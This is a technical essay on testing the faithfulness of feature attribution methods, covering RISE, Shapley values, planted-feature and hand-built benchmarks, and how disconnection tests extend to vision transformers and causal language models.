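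Game theory's standard correction is the Banzhaf value, which is the average output with a feature present minus the average output with it absent. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares RISE with this value. RISE calculates only the first average. For an ignored feature the two averages are equal, so the Banzhaf value is zero. When every feature has an even chance of being visible, subtracting the overall average output from the RISE score gives half the Banzhaf value. In the grid example, the Banzhaf values are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

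RISE's inventors had little reason to notice the offset. They evaluated their maps by removing or adding pixels in order of importance and by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither the order nor the highest-scoring pixel. The offset does change the localisation score, which adds up credit, and it matters to anyone who interprets the scores as amounts. Part of RISE's poor performance on DiFull may therefore come from the offset, which doesn't affect users who need only a ranking of the pixels.

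Sampling noise is a second cause, and subtracting the average doesn't remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues estimate a pixel's score from $N$ masks by adding up the outputs for the masks that keep it, then dividing the sum by $N$ times the probability of keeping it. Suppose the output is 0.5 for every mask, so no pixel has any influence. With 1,000 masks and a probability of 0.5, we expect each pixel to be visible 500 times, but a difference of 20 is common. A pixel visible 520 times gets 0.52, and one visible 480 times gets 0.48. Subtracting 0.5 leaves the first pixel with a score of 0.02, which the localisation score counts as credit.

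Dividing by the number of times each pixel was actually visible would give both pixels exactly 0.5. In real pictures the output varies from mask to mask, so some noise would remain, and only more masks would reduce it.

The two causes together fit the results on the image grids. Using more masks made little difference, as we would expect if the offset caused much of the misplaced credit. But the offset should be nearly constant across the disconnected cells, so it cannot explain why many of the maps looked noisy.

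The shape of the masks adds a smaller error near the boundary. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid, enlarge it smoothly and shift it randomly, partly because hiding pixels independently can cause erratic changes in the output. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to be visible together. A disconnected pixel beside the connected cell is visible more often when its connected neighbours are, so its expected score is above the average and it keeps some credit after the correction.

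### Shapley values and correlated inputs

For Shapley values, write $v(S)$ for the value of the game when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $D$, the average contribution of feature $i$ over all joining orders is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. The difficulty is that a model normally needs values for all its inputs, so the user has to decide what it means for some of them to be unknown.

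The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $X$ is a random case from the data, and $\bar S$ contains the features not in $S$. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

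Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At the input (1, 1), the games have these values:

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional game, $x_2$ changes nothing whether it joins first or second, so it gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 0.5. In the conditional game, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2$ raises the value from 0.5 to 1 if it joins first and adds nothing if it joins second. Its average contribution is 0.25, and $x_1$ gets the other 0.25.

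More copies make the problem worse. If the data contain nine unused features that always equal $x_1$, each of the ten features gets 0.05, so 90% of the credit goes to inputs that the model ignores.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a linear model that predicts diabetes using only three of ten variables. Conditional Shapley values also give credit to the other seven, while a version that replaces unknown features with fixed baseline values gives those seven zero. The paper traces the conditional version's failure to cooperative game theory having nothing that corresponds to a data distribution. Once the game includes the data's correlations, a feature that the function ignores can still affect it.

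The repeated class in DiFull would cause the same problem if a user calculated conditional Shapley values for whole cells, using data from grids built in the same way. A butterfly at the bottom right would then imply that there is also one at the top left. Suppose the top-left butterfly logit averages 0 over all grids and 10 over grids with butterflies in those corners, and is 12 for this grid. If we ignore information from the other two cells, the disconnected bottom-right butterfly contributes 10 when it is added before the connected top-left one and 0 when it is added after. It gets 5 of the 12 units of credit, although it cannot affect the logit.

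### The case for crediting an unused input

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional version, arguing that it is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it gives removal-based explanations a meaning in terms of information. In the example, knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output perfectly, so $x_2$ deserves the same credit as $x_1$ if we want to know which inputs carry information about the prediction.

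The conditional version also avoids inputs that never occur. When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional version averages the outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 1), but (0, 1) never occurs in the data. With photographs, it would combine pixels from unrelated pictures. The network's output for such images may be as odd as ResNet-50's was for photographs covered with black squares. An interventional explanation can therefore depend heavily on behaviour that would never matter in use.

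Now compare $f = x_1$ with a second model, $g = x_2$, that gives the same output in every case that occurs. The conditional version credits both features equally in both models, while the interventional version credits only $x_1$ in $f$ and only $x_2$ in $g$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and the dummy axiom together determine the attributions when a function uses a single feature, because that feature must get the whole change from the baseline. A method with both properties must therefore give $f$ and $g$ different maps. A method that gives the same map to any two models that agree on all the real data must violate one of these properties.

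Which to give up depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and ignores ethnicity, but the two are strongly correlated. Conditional Shapley values would credit ethnicity, which could alert an auditor to indirect discrimination. But they could give much the same result for a model that used ethnicity and ignored postcode, and the auditor would want to tell the two models apart.

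A disconnection test checks credit against what the model itself can use, so any credit for $x_2$ in the first model counts as an error. This is a good reason not to present conditional Shapley values as showing what the model used, but they can still be useful for studying what the inputs reveal. They are also harder to calculate, since the user has to estimate how each set of known features constrains the others.

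Conditional removal does not always break the dummy axiom. PredDiff, another method in Covert and colleagues' survey, also draws missing values conditionally, but it removes only one feature at a time from the full input. Removing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ in place, so the output doesn't change and $x_2$ gets zero. Removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output either, because its value can be inferred from $x_2$, so $x_1$ also gets zero even though it is the only feature the model uses. The Shapley calculation credits the ignored feature $x_2$ only because it includes sets in which $x_2$ is present but $x_1$ is missing.

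A user may not be able to tell from a method's name which version a program has calculated. Covert and colleagues list SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for explaining models, as using either conditional or interventional removal. KernelSHAP, which is widely used to estimate Shapley values, is interventional, while TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, takes its distribution from the trees. A user can test a program by adding a copy of an important feature to the data, leaving the model unchanged so that it ignores the copy, and checking whether the copy gets any credit.

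## Why not plant irrelevant features in the data, or build the whole network by hand?

A disconnection test can show that a method credits inputs that could not have affected the output, but it doesn't check the rest of the attribution map. Researchers have tried to learn more about which inputs matter by controlling the training data, generating special test images or setting a network's weights by hand. Some of these designs can show that a method misses an important input, which a disconnection test can't, but most leave some doubt about what the network uses.

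### Planting a clue in the training data

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. A network trained on both sets might learn to predict cancer from the stamp, and its developers would want an attribution map to reveal this. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, set up a comparable case with photographs of two similar bird species. They replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the photographs predicted the label. Then they altered every photograph that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that classifies new photographs well must therefore be using the alteration.

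More generally, if the experimenters keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With coin flips, this limit is 50%. Each pair of species had 200 test pictures, and the chance of guessing 95% of them correctly is less than 1 in $10^{40}$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 of them passed 95% accuracy. For these networks they measured how much attribution fell in the region $F$ that the alteration could change:

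$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. This resembles the localisation score but also counts the size of negative scores. They expected values close to 100%, and none of the five methods reached them consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69% with regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, where an evenly spread map would get 40%.

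Some of the other 31% may have gone to pixels that affected the networks' output. High accuracy limits how often the bird changes the predicted class, but not how far it moves the logit. Suppose the logit is $10w - 5 + u$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and 0 without, and $u$ depends on the bird and lies between −4 and 4. The logit is then positive with a watermark and negative without one, so a network that predicts the class from its sign is always right. But a different bird can move the logit by up to 8, almost as much as the watermark's 10. A faithful map of this logit would give the bird considerable credit, and the test would count that credit as an error. Zhou and colleagues point out that other features can account for at most the 5% of pictures that the networks get wrong, but this limit applies only to the predicted classes.

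Zhou and colleagues did avoid another mistake, which is to overlook that a network can use the absence of a clue. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can look only at the top edge and choose the second class when that edge is empty. A map that highlights the empty edge is then correct. The region $F$ therefore includes every place that any of the alterations could have changed. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for often ignoring absent clues, including the one that *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used to show that certain methods are more likely to credit unimportant features.

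They also trained a network on an earlier set of dog and bird pictures whose backgrounds always matched the label. Its designers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. But the network could classify the pictures using the animal, the background or both, so the data did not determine which it used. Replacing the labels with coin flips removes this ambiguity.

A similar experiment with text used beer reviews with random labels. The experimenters changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network classified more than 97% of reviews correctly. It reads a review in both directions and then takes a weighted average over the words. People sometimes use the weights, called attention, as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

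Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as attribution. Their result is evidence against reading attention weights as scores for words, but the weights may still describe their own layer correctly. By the time the network computes attention, its representation of "beer" in "the beer" may already contain information about "the". The error would then come from assigning a late layer's scores to the inputs at the same positions, as with Grad-CAM under layer masking.

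### A block without information about the label

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted a feature that does not help predict the class. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

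A ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, but their gradients highlighted both the digit and the null block. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage because the null block is where other images have their digit.

They checked that the networks ignored the null block by setting all its pixels to zero, which left almost every prediction unchanged. This check uses only one replacement and compares the predicted class instead of the logit, so it doesn't establish that the block is disconnected. The block is almost certainly connected, since the networks have learned to recognise digits in both positions.

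Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for simplified data, in which each input has $d$ blocks and the signal is in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. They show that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of the same non-zero size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest.

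An example with ten blocks of one number each and no noise shows why. The classifier's output depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. If $x_3 = 1$ and the other four are 0, the gradient is the same for all five, because raising any of them would change the output in the same way. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity but doesn't show which number produced the current output. Input×Gradient does, because it gives zero to the four inputs that are zero.

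On BlockMNIST, multiplying by the input would not solve the problem, because the null block contains lines. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Occlusion all highlighted the null block too. Occlusion gives a patch a nonzero score only if covering it changes the logit, so the networks must have responded to the null block at least slightly. A heat map doesn't show how strongly they responded, since software usually rescales the scores for display.

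Two further experiments, which changed the network but not the attribution method, support this explanation. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. Networks trained on these images were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to rely mainly on the top block. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, also removed the highlight from the null block.

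With the digit fixed at the top, relevance propagation still highlighted the null block in the ResNet-18, while the other methods did not. This looks more like an error of the method, but proving it would require cutting the block's connection to the output.

Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient reflects what would happen if the null block changed, but argue that it still misleads people who want to know which part of this image mattered. That is a fair criticism of how people use gradients, but it depends on whether the map is supposed to show the effect of changing the input or which parts of this image mattered. A disconnected region should get no credit in either case.

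### Uninformative features that improve predictions

A feature can also tell us nothing about the label and still be essential to the network. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let $n$ be noise unrelated to it, and let the two inputs be

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

Although $x_2$ alone doesn't help to predict $y$, the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right because it uses $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies such features, which statisticians call suppressors. In a photograph, a patch of wall could be a suppressor if it helps the network to correct for the colour of the light on a bird.

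With $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and Input×Gradient scores them 4 and −3. The scores add up to the output of 1, and a map that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would misrepresent the model. Yet *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of image benchmarks with planted shapes, counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the designers tied it to the label. By that rule, giving a pure suppressor any credit is a mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also criticises popular attribution methods for consistently giving suppressors credit.

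The rule makes sense for a biologist who wants to know which genes are associated with a disease and would waste time studying a suppressor. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model does use the suppressor. Conditional Shapley values have the reverse problem, because they credit inputs that the model ignores.

Cai and colleagues point out that a trained network may also leave an informative feature completely unused if another feature provides the same information. Even perfect knowledge of the data is therefore not enough to determine the correct map.

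### Generating a patch that leaves the output unchanged

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, start from a trained network and search for inputs with known effects. They take an image of random noise and adjust the pixels of a patch $p$ until it activates class $a$. Then they adjust a second patch, $q$, so that it activates another class, $b$, but leaves the output for $a$ unchanged. Write $\Phi_a$ for the network's output for class $a$, with the patches present in the image in brackets, and $\mathcal{L}_b(q)$ for a quantity that is small when $q$ activates class $b$. The search minimises

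$$\mathcal{L}_b(q) + \big(\Phi_a(p,q) - \Phi_a(p)\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(q) - \Phi_a(\varnothing)\big)^2.$$

The two squared terms measure how much $q$ changes the output for class $a$ when $p$ is present and when it is absent. If both are zero, $q$ is a null player in a game with these two patches. The test then measures how much of the attribution for $a$ falls on $q$.

The main advantage is that the network needs no retraining, altered connections or special data. The same approach can produce two patches that each fully activate a class on their own. A good attribution method should then divide the credit between them.

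But $q$ is null only in a narrow sense. The search compares one patch with one noise image, and a different patch in the same place, or the same patch in a photograph, could change the output for $a$. Even within the game, the number of conditions doubles with each added patch, so with ten patches the tester would have to check $q$ with all $2^9 = 512$ combinations of the other nine. The search also makes the differences small but not necessarily zero.

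A patch with no overall effect can also contain pixels that matter. Suppose the output for $a$ includes $5q_1 - 5q_2$, and both pixels of $q$ are white (1) in the patch and black (0) in the reference image. Adding the patch changes nothing, because 5 − 5 = 0, but changing either pixel alone would change the output. Integrated Gradients would correctly give the pixels 5 and −5, and a score that counts only positive attribution would count the 5 as an error. The signals here cancel only for this patch, whereas in the cancelling pair that Rao and colleagues added to their grid network, they cancelled whatever the region contained.

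In a related criticism, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that generated patches are unlike the images the network learned from, and that it remains unclear which parts of a patch contribute and how.

### Setting every weight by hand

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a network trained on planted data will use all the features planted for it. As a demonstration, they trained a network on just two images, one per class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near an edge, and the other had two circles in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly. It still classified both correctly when given only the objects near the edge, but got just one right when given only the central objects.

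They conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. The accuracy figures don't prove this, because the objects could have changed the logits without changing the predicted class. Two training images are also far fewer than any real benchmark would use. The experiment does show that a network can reach perfect training accuracy while making little use of a planted feature.

Their solution is to design the network along with the data and calculate all its weights. The main example finds the most common colour among four coloured patches on a dark grey background. Its basic component recognises a whole number $N$ using only ReLU units:

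$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To recognise 5, the network subtracts $I_{>5}(x)$ from $I_{>4}(x)$. This gives 0 − 0 = 0 for an input of 4, 1 − 0 = 1 for 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 for 6. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match, so the network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. Further layers count the matching pixels, and the count for each colour is that colour's logit.

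The designers therefore know what every pixel does. They assign 1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other patch colours, which reduce the winner's probability, and 0 to the background. A second network counts white pixels and returns the remainder when the count is divided by 30. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which makes it large enough to resemble a small ordinary classifier.

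With a complete answer key $g_j$, the experimenters can measure both misplaced and missing credit. They scale the scores $a_j$ to lie between −1 and 1 and calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

Suppose only the first two of four pixels matter, so the key is (1, 1, 0, 0), and an attribution map assigns (1, 0.2, 0.4, 0). Precision is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, since a quarter of the credit is misplaced. Recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6, because the second pixel gets too little credit. A disconnection test provides information about precision but can't measure recall.

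A method passes if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is at least 0.5. The results on the colour network depended heavily on settings:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the experimenters ignored signs and failed when they scored positive or negative credit separately.
- LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into segments and passed with two others, though one of these fell short of a stricter threshold of 0.6.
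- Integrated Gradients and Occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the dark grey of the background.
- Grad-CAM passed when the experimenters considered only positive credit and blurred the answer key to match its coarse maps. It found most of the relevant pixels, but stretching the map spread credit beyond them.

The failure with a black baseline shows that even a complete answer key depends on the choice of baseline. The designers built the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, so replacing a grey background pixel with black can change the output. Integrated Gradients may therefore be right to give that pixel credit for the change from black. The key gives it zero because it is based on a grey baseline.

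The remainder network has a similar problem, because knowing the whole function doesn't settle how to divide the credit among pixels. If an image has 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the same as for an all-black image. Every white pixel counts equally, so exact Shapley values with a black baseline would divide a total of 0 equally and give each pixel 0. The answer key gives each of them 1, because removing any one would change the remainder.

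Zhang and colleagues also used the network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar colours to examine tests that add or remove pixels and measure the change in output. They ranked eight attribution methods with three such tests and compared each ranking with the one from the answer key. The rank correlations were 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for a test that removes random sets of pixels. In a version of the network that did not respond to unfamiliar colours, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. With only eight methods, a few changes of order can shift these figures a lot. But all three rose, which fits what Jain and colleagues found when they painted black squares on photographs.

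### One behaviour at a time

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, extended the idea to a collection of small networks, most of which isolate one behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. They ran each test on a hand-built network and on one trained for the same task.

Every method did well on a simple weighted sum. The methods differed when a feature's value was zero but still affected the output, as a heart rate of zero would affect a prediction of death. Input×Gradient always gives such a feature a score of zero. Its mean squared error on the hand-built network was 11.9, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling had no measurable error.

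One of the tests comes close to a disconnection test. Some inputs add the same constant to every class's logit, so their effects cancel and they cannot change the probabilities, though they are still connected to each logit. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, gave these inputs a lot of credit when run in Captum, a widely used software library. Its average error was 62.9, while the other methods had no error on the hand-built network. Lee and colleagues traced the problem, a kind of fault that is much easier to find with an exact answer key, to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong point. When they explained the logits and applied the step as DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended, the error fell to zero.

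Hand-built networks can also make a method look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In one test, a second feature cancels the effect of the first, as in $\text{ReLU}(x - 10c)$ with $x = 3$ and $c = 1$. The output and the gradient are both zero, so Input×Gradient assigns zero to both features. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same, while Shapley values give them 1.5 and −1.5. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The comparison is imperfect because the trained network had not learned the task exactly, but its attributions were scored against those for the function it was supposed to compute.

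The image and text tests in the collection use trained networks, so, as with planted data, a network may use features unrelated to the label. When the background was unrelated to the label, about 95% of the credit in a convolutional network's attribution maps fell on the shape that determined the class, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the attribution methods may have worked less well on that network.

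The text test uses a language model that the researchers trained to give a fixed response to a trigger word. The attribution method that removes one word at a time got a perfect score of 1.0 for crediting the trigger in a version of the model that responded reliably, but only 0.08 in a less reliable version. The method was the same, so the drop must be due to the model.

### What each design makes certain

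| Design | Network | What the tester knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted data | Ordinary, but trained on special data | Which features predict the label | Which features affect the logit, and how much |
| Generated patches | Ordinary and unchanged | That one patch barely changes the output in a few noise images | The effect of its individual pixels, and of the patch elsewhere |
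| Hand-set weights | Artificial | The whole function | Whether the result carries over to trained networks |
| Cut connections | Trained, with some paths missing | That a region cannot affect the output | The correct credit everywhere else |

Failing on a hand-built network proves that a method isn't reliable for every network, but passing is little evidence that it's reliable for trained ones. Zhang and colleagues take this position and offer their test only as a way to catch unfaithful methods. Cutting connections is closer to real use because the remaining weights come from training, as in DiFull and the masked VGG network.

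Developers who want to know whether a method would reveal a watermark in their own data still have good reason to plant one. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing this before relying on the method. Developers can also apply the check used for cuts to the supposedly irrelevant area, to see how strongly the network responds to it. If the logit hardly changes but the map assigns the area a large share of the attribution, the method is probably at fault.

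## Can transformers and language models be tested in the same way?

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work, so their findings may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them varieties of vision transformer, and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Someone would have to run the disconnection test again on transformers. Disconnecting part of the input from the output is harder there, because in most transformers any part of the input can influence any other part within a single layer.

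### How attention mixes positions

A transformer divides its input into tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in a vision transformer it is a square patch of the image, often 16 pixels wide. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and receives a code for the token's position.

Each attention layer computes three new lists from every token, called its query, key and value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ to get a match score $s_{ij}$, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values with those weights:

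$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The layer then adds the result $o_i$ to whatever position $i$ already contained. Real layers do this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

A 3 × 3 filter takes input from nine neighbouring positions, but an attention layer of this kind takes input from every position. After one layer, the position that started as a patch of the butterfly's wing can contain information from a far corner of the leaf. A position in a late layer therefore no longer represents a single patch of the image, and no local receptive field limits how far its score can be from the pixels responsible.

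Grad-CAM has a further problem with transformers. In the original vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token, an extra token that contains no part of the image and collects information from the patches. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the class token and the softmax break the assumptions behind Grad-CAM. For example, the activations at the patch positions are not used after the last attention layer, so they are disconnected from the logit even though every patch of the image can affect it. Grad-CAM would give a blank map if applied to those activations. It can be applied just before that layer instead, but the gradient at each position then depends on how strongly the class token attends to that position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which loses information in this case, although it is harmless in the last layer of an ordinary ResNet.

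### A token with a value of zero

Suppose a position gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 to two tokens with values 5 and 0. The output is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The second token's weight times its value is zero, but the token still lowers the output by taking up most of the weight. If the tester hides it before the softmax, by setting its match score to minus infinity, the first token gets all the weight and the output rises to 5.

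Cutting after the softmax does not disconnect the second token. If the tester changes that token's weight from 0.8 to zero and leaves the first token's weight at 0.2, the output stays at 1, but the 0.2 still depends on the second token's key. If the tester then replaces the second token with one that matches the query only as well as the first does, the weights before the cut become 0.5 and 0.5, and the output after the same cut is 2.5.

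In general, hiding token $j$ before the softmax changes the output from $o$ to $o_{-j}$, where

$$o - o_{-j} = \frac{a_j\,(v_j - o)}{1 - a_j}.$$

Hiding a token has no effect if the token has no weight or if its value equals the output. A third token with a value of 1 could be added to the example with any nonzero weight, and hiding it would not change the output. It would still be connected, because changing its value to 10 would change the output. Comparing the output with and without a token can therefore miss an influence, just as painting a region black can.

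The tester also has to hide the token in every layer. If the second token is hidden only in layer 2, the first position has already mixed it in during layer 1 and passes on a value that depends on it. Even a token hidden from all the others can still affect a prediction made at its own position, because each layer adds its result to what is already there.

Attribution methods give different answers for the two-token example. Raw attention weights give 0.2 and 0.8. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers generally consider such weights unfaithful as explanations. Mehri and colleagues treat the weights as constants, so the gradient passes only through the values, and multiplying values by gradients gives 1 and 0. These scores add up to the output but leave out the second token's effect on the weights. A disconnection test couldn't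 detect that omission, because both tokens are connected to the output.

### Cutting a vision transformer

One option with transformers is to leave image patches out, because attention can average over any number of tokens, while a convolutional filter needs a complete grid. The tester adds the position codes before dropping the unwanted patches, so the remaining ones keep their places. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misclassified images with black squares as crosswords, and they proposed using transformers to avoid this problem because patches can be dropped instead of blacked out.

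Leaving patches out disconnects them completely, but it makes the test easy to pass. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the disconnected butterfly on DiFull because the butterfly still had activations, whereas an omitted patch has none. The test would still be useful for methods that only alter the input and observe the output, such as RISE.

An attention mask is closer to DiFull. In a 2 × 2 grid of pictures, each 224 pixels wide, every picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches and has its own class token, for a total of 197 tokens. In every layer, the tester sets the match score between tokens of different pictures to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to the 197 in its own cell. The logit from the first cell's class token is then $g_c(x_1)$, just as in DiFull. If each cell also reuses the position codes of a single picture, the network gives exactly the same results as if it had processed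 the four pictures separately, and it needs no retraining.

A counterpart to DiPart would give each cell its own class token without the mask. This would disconnect nothing in the image, because the patches of all four pictures would mix in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network influence crosses the cell boundary gradually.

Testing some newer designs takes more care. Swin restricts attention to small windows but shifts them between layers, so information still spreads. The tester would have to keep every window and every patch merge from crossing the cell boundary. EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear formula that takes less compute. This formula has no exponential to set to zero, so the tester would have to remove the hidden tokens directly from the sums, including any sum used to normalise the result.

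The formulas allow some predictions about how methods would do on the masked grid, though there seem to be no published measurements. Gradient methods should pass and Grad-CAM should fail, for the same reasons as on DiFull. Attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, should pass. It combines the attention weights $A_L$ of successive layers by

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

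where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for what each position keeps. If no layer has any weight between cells, the product has none either. But the formula does not involve the class at all, so rollout gives the same map for the butterfly logit as for any other. Nishankar and colleagues found that it localised poorly on the one transformer where they could apply it. A perfect score on the masked grid would say little about its maps.

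### Words that come too late

Many language models contain a disconnected region without any alteration. They predict each token from the ones before it, and a causal mask stops every position from reading later ones. If $f_t$ is a logit for the prediction made at position $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens, then

$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_n) = g(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

In a causal language model, every token after position $t$ is strictly disconnected from the output at position $t$. In the text "The butterfly landed on the leaf. Later the butterfly flew away," the second "butterfly" cannot affect the logit for "leaf", so it can serve the same purpose as the second butterfly in a DiFull grid. A method that highlights important words wherever they occur would credit both. Conditional Shapley values could also credit the second one, because it makes the first easier to guess.

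The tester should still check the disconnection by trying several different later texts. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of a layer, make tokens compete for limited places, so a later token might displace an earlier one.

The test works only if the method scores the whole text. Many programs score only the tokens before the prediction, and some methods are defined so that they always pass. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning into units, such as sentences, and estimate how much each one influenced the others. Their equations set the influence of later units on earlier ones to zero. These zeros are correct, but they don't show whether the method divides credit properly among the earlier units.

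To disconnect an earlier word, the tester needs an additional mask and must specify which output the word is disconnected from. Suppose a prompt mentions Rome, the model writes a line of reasoning about Rome, and then it answers. The tester can keep the reasoning fixed and hide the prompt's "Rome" from every other position in every layer. The word is then disconnected from the logit of the answer, but it may still have caused the model to write that line. The tester must also recompute any keys and values stored from an earlier run without the mask, because they already contain information from the hidden word.

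*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between explaining a model's next prediction and explaining which part of the prompt led to its answer. Words the model has already generated are inputs to its next prediction, so they may deserve a lot of credit for it. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating that credit as an explanation of how the prompt led to the answer.

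### Measuring the effect of removal

Researchers already hide tokens to evaluate attribution maps, but they do it in removal experiments, which measure influence.

Mehri and colleagues tested attribution methods on vision transformers by hiding the most influential features first and recording how far accuracy fell. Higher scores are better. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a random order scored 26.5, Input×Gradient scored 34.4, and Input×Gradient with their corrected gradients scored 38.6. The best of their corrected methods scored over 63. Wróbel and colleagues likewise tracked the probability of the target class as they removed pixels.

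In language models, deleting a word moves later words forward. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, avoided this by changing the attention mask so that no position could attend to the hidden token. They tested their method, MACS, on 350 questions about short texts, hiding up to 20% of each text. One of their measures compares how much hiding the highest-ranked tokens damages the model's answer with how much hiding the lowest-ranked ones does. MACS scored 0.315, a version of relevance propagation for transformers 0.323, attention rollout 0.082 and a random ranking about zero.

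In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also hide tokens by masking them across all layers and heads. They define a source's influence as the effect of removing it, and train their method, AT2, to predict that effect from attention weights. Training takes 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Once trained, AT2 did about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text.

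AT2 gives each attention head one coefficient, so a single head cannot give one token a positive score and another a negative one. In the two-token example, hiding the first token lowers the output from 1 to 0, while hiding the second raises it to 5. The attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8 match the 1:4 ratio of the effects' sizes but not their opposite signs. Other heads could make up for this in a real model.

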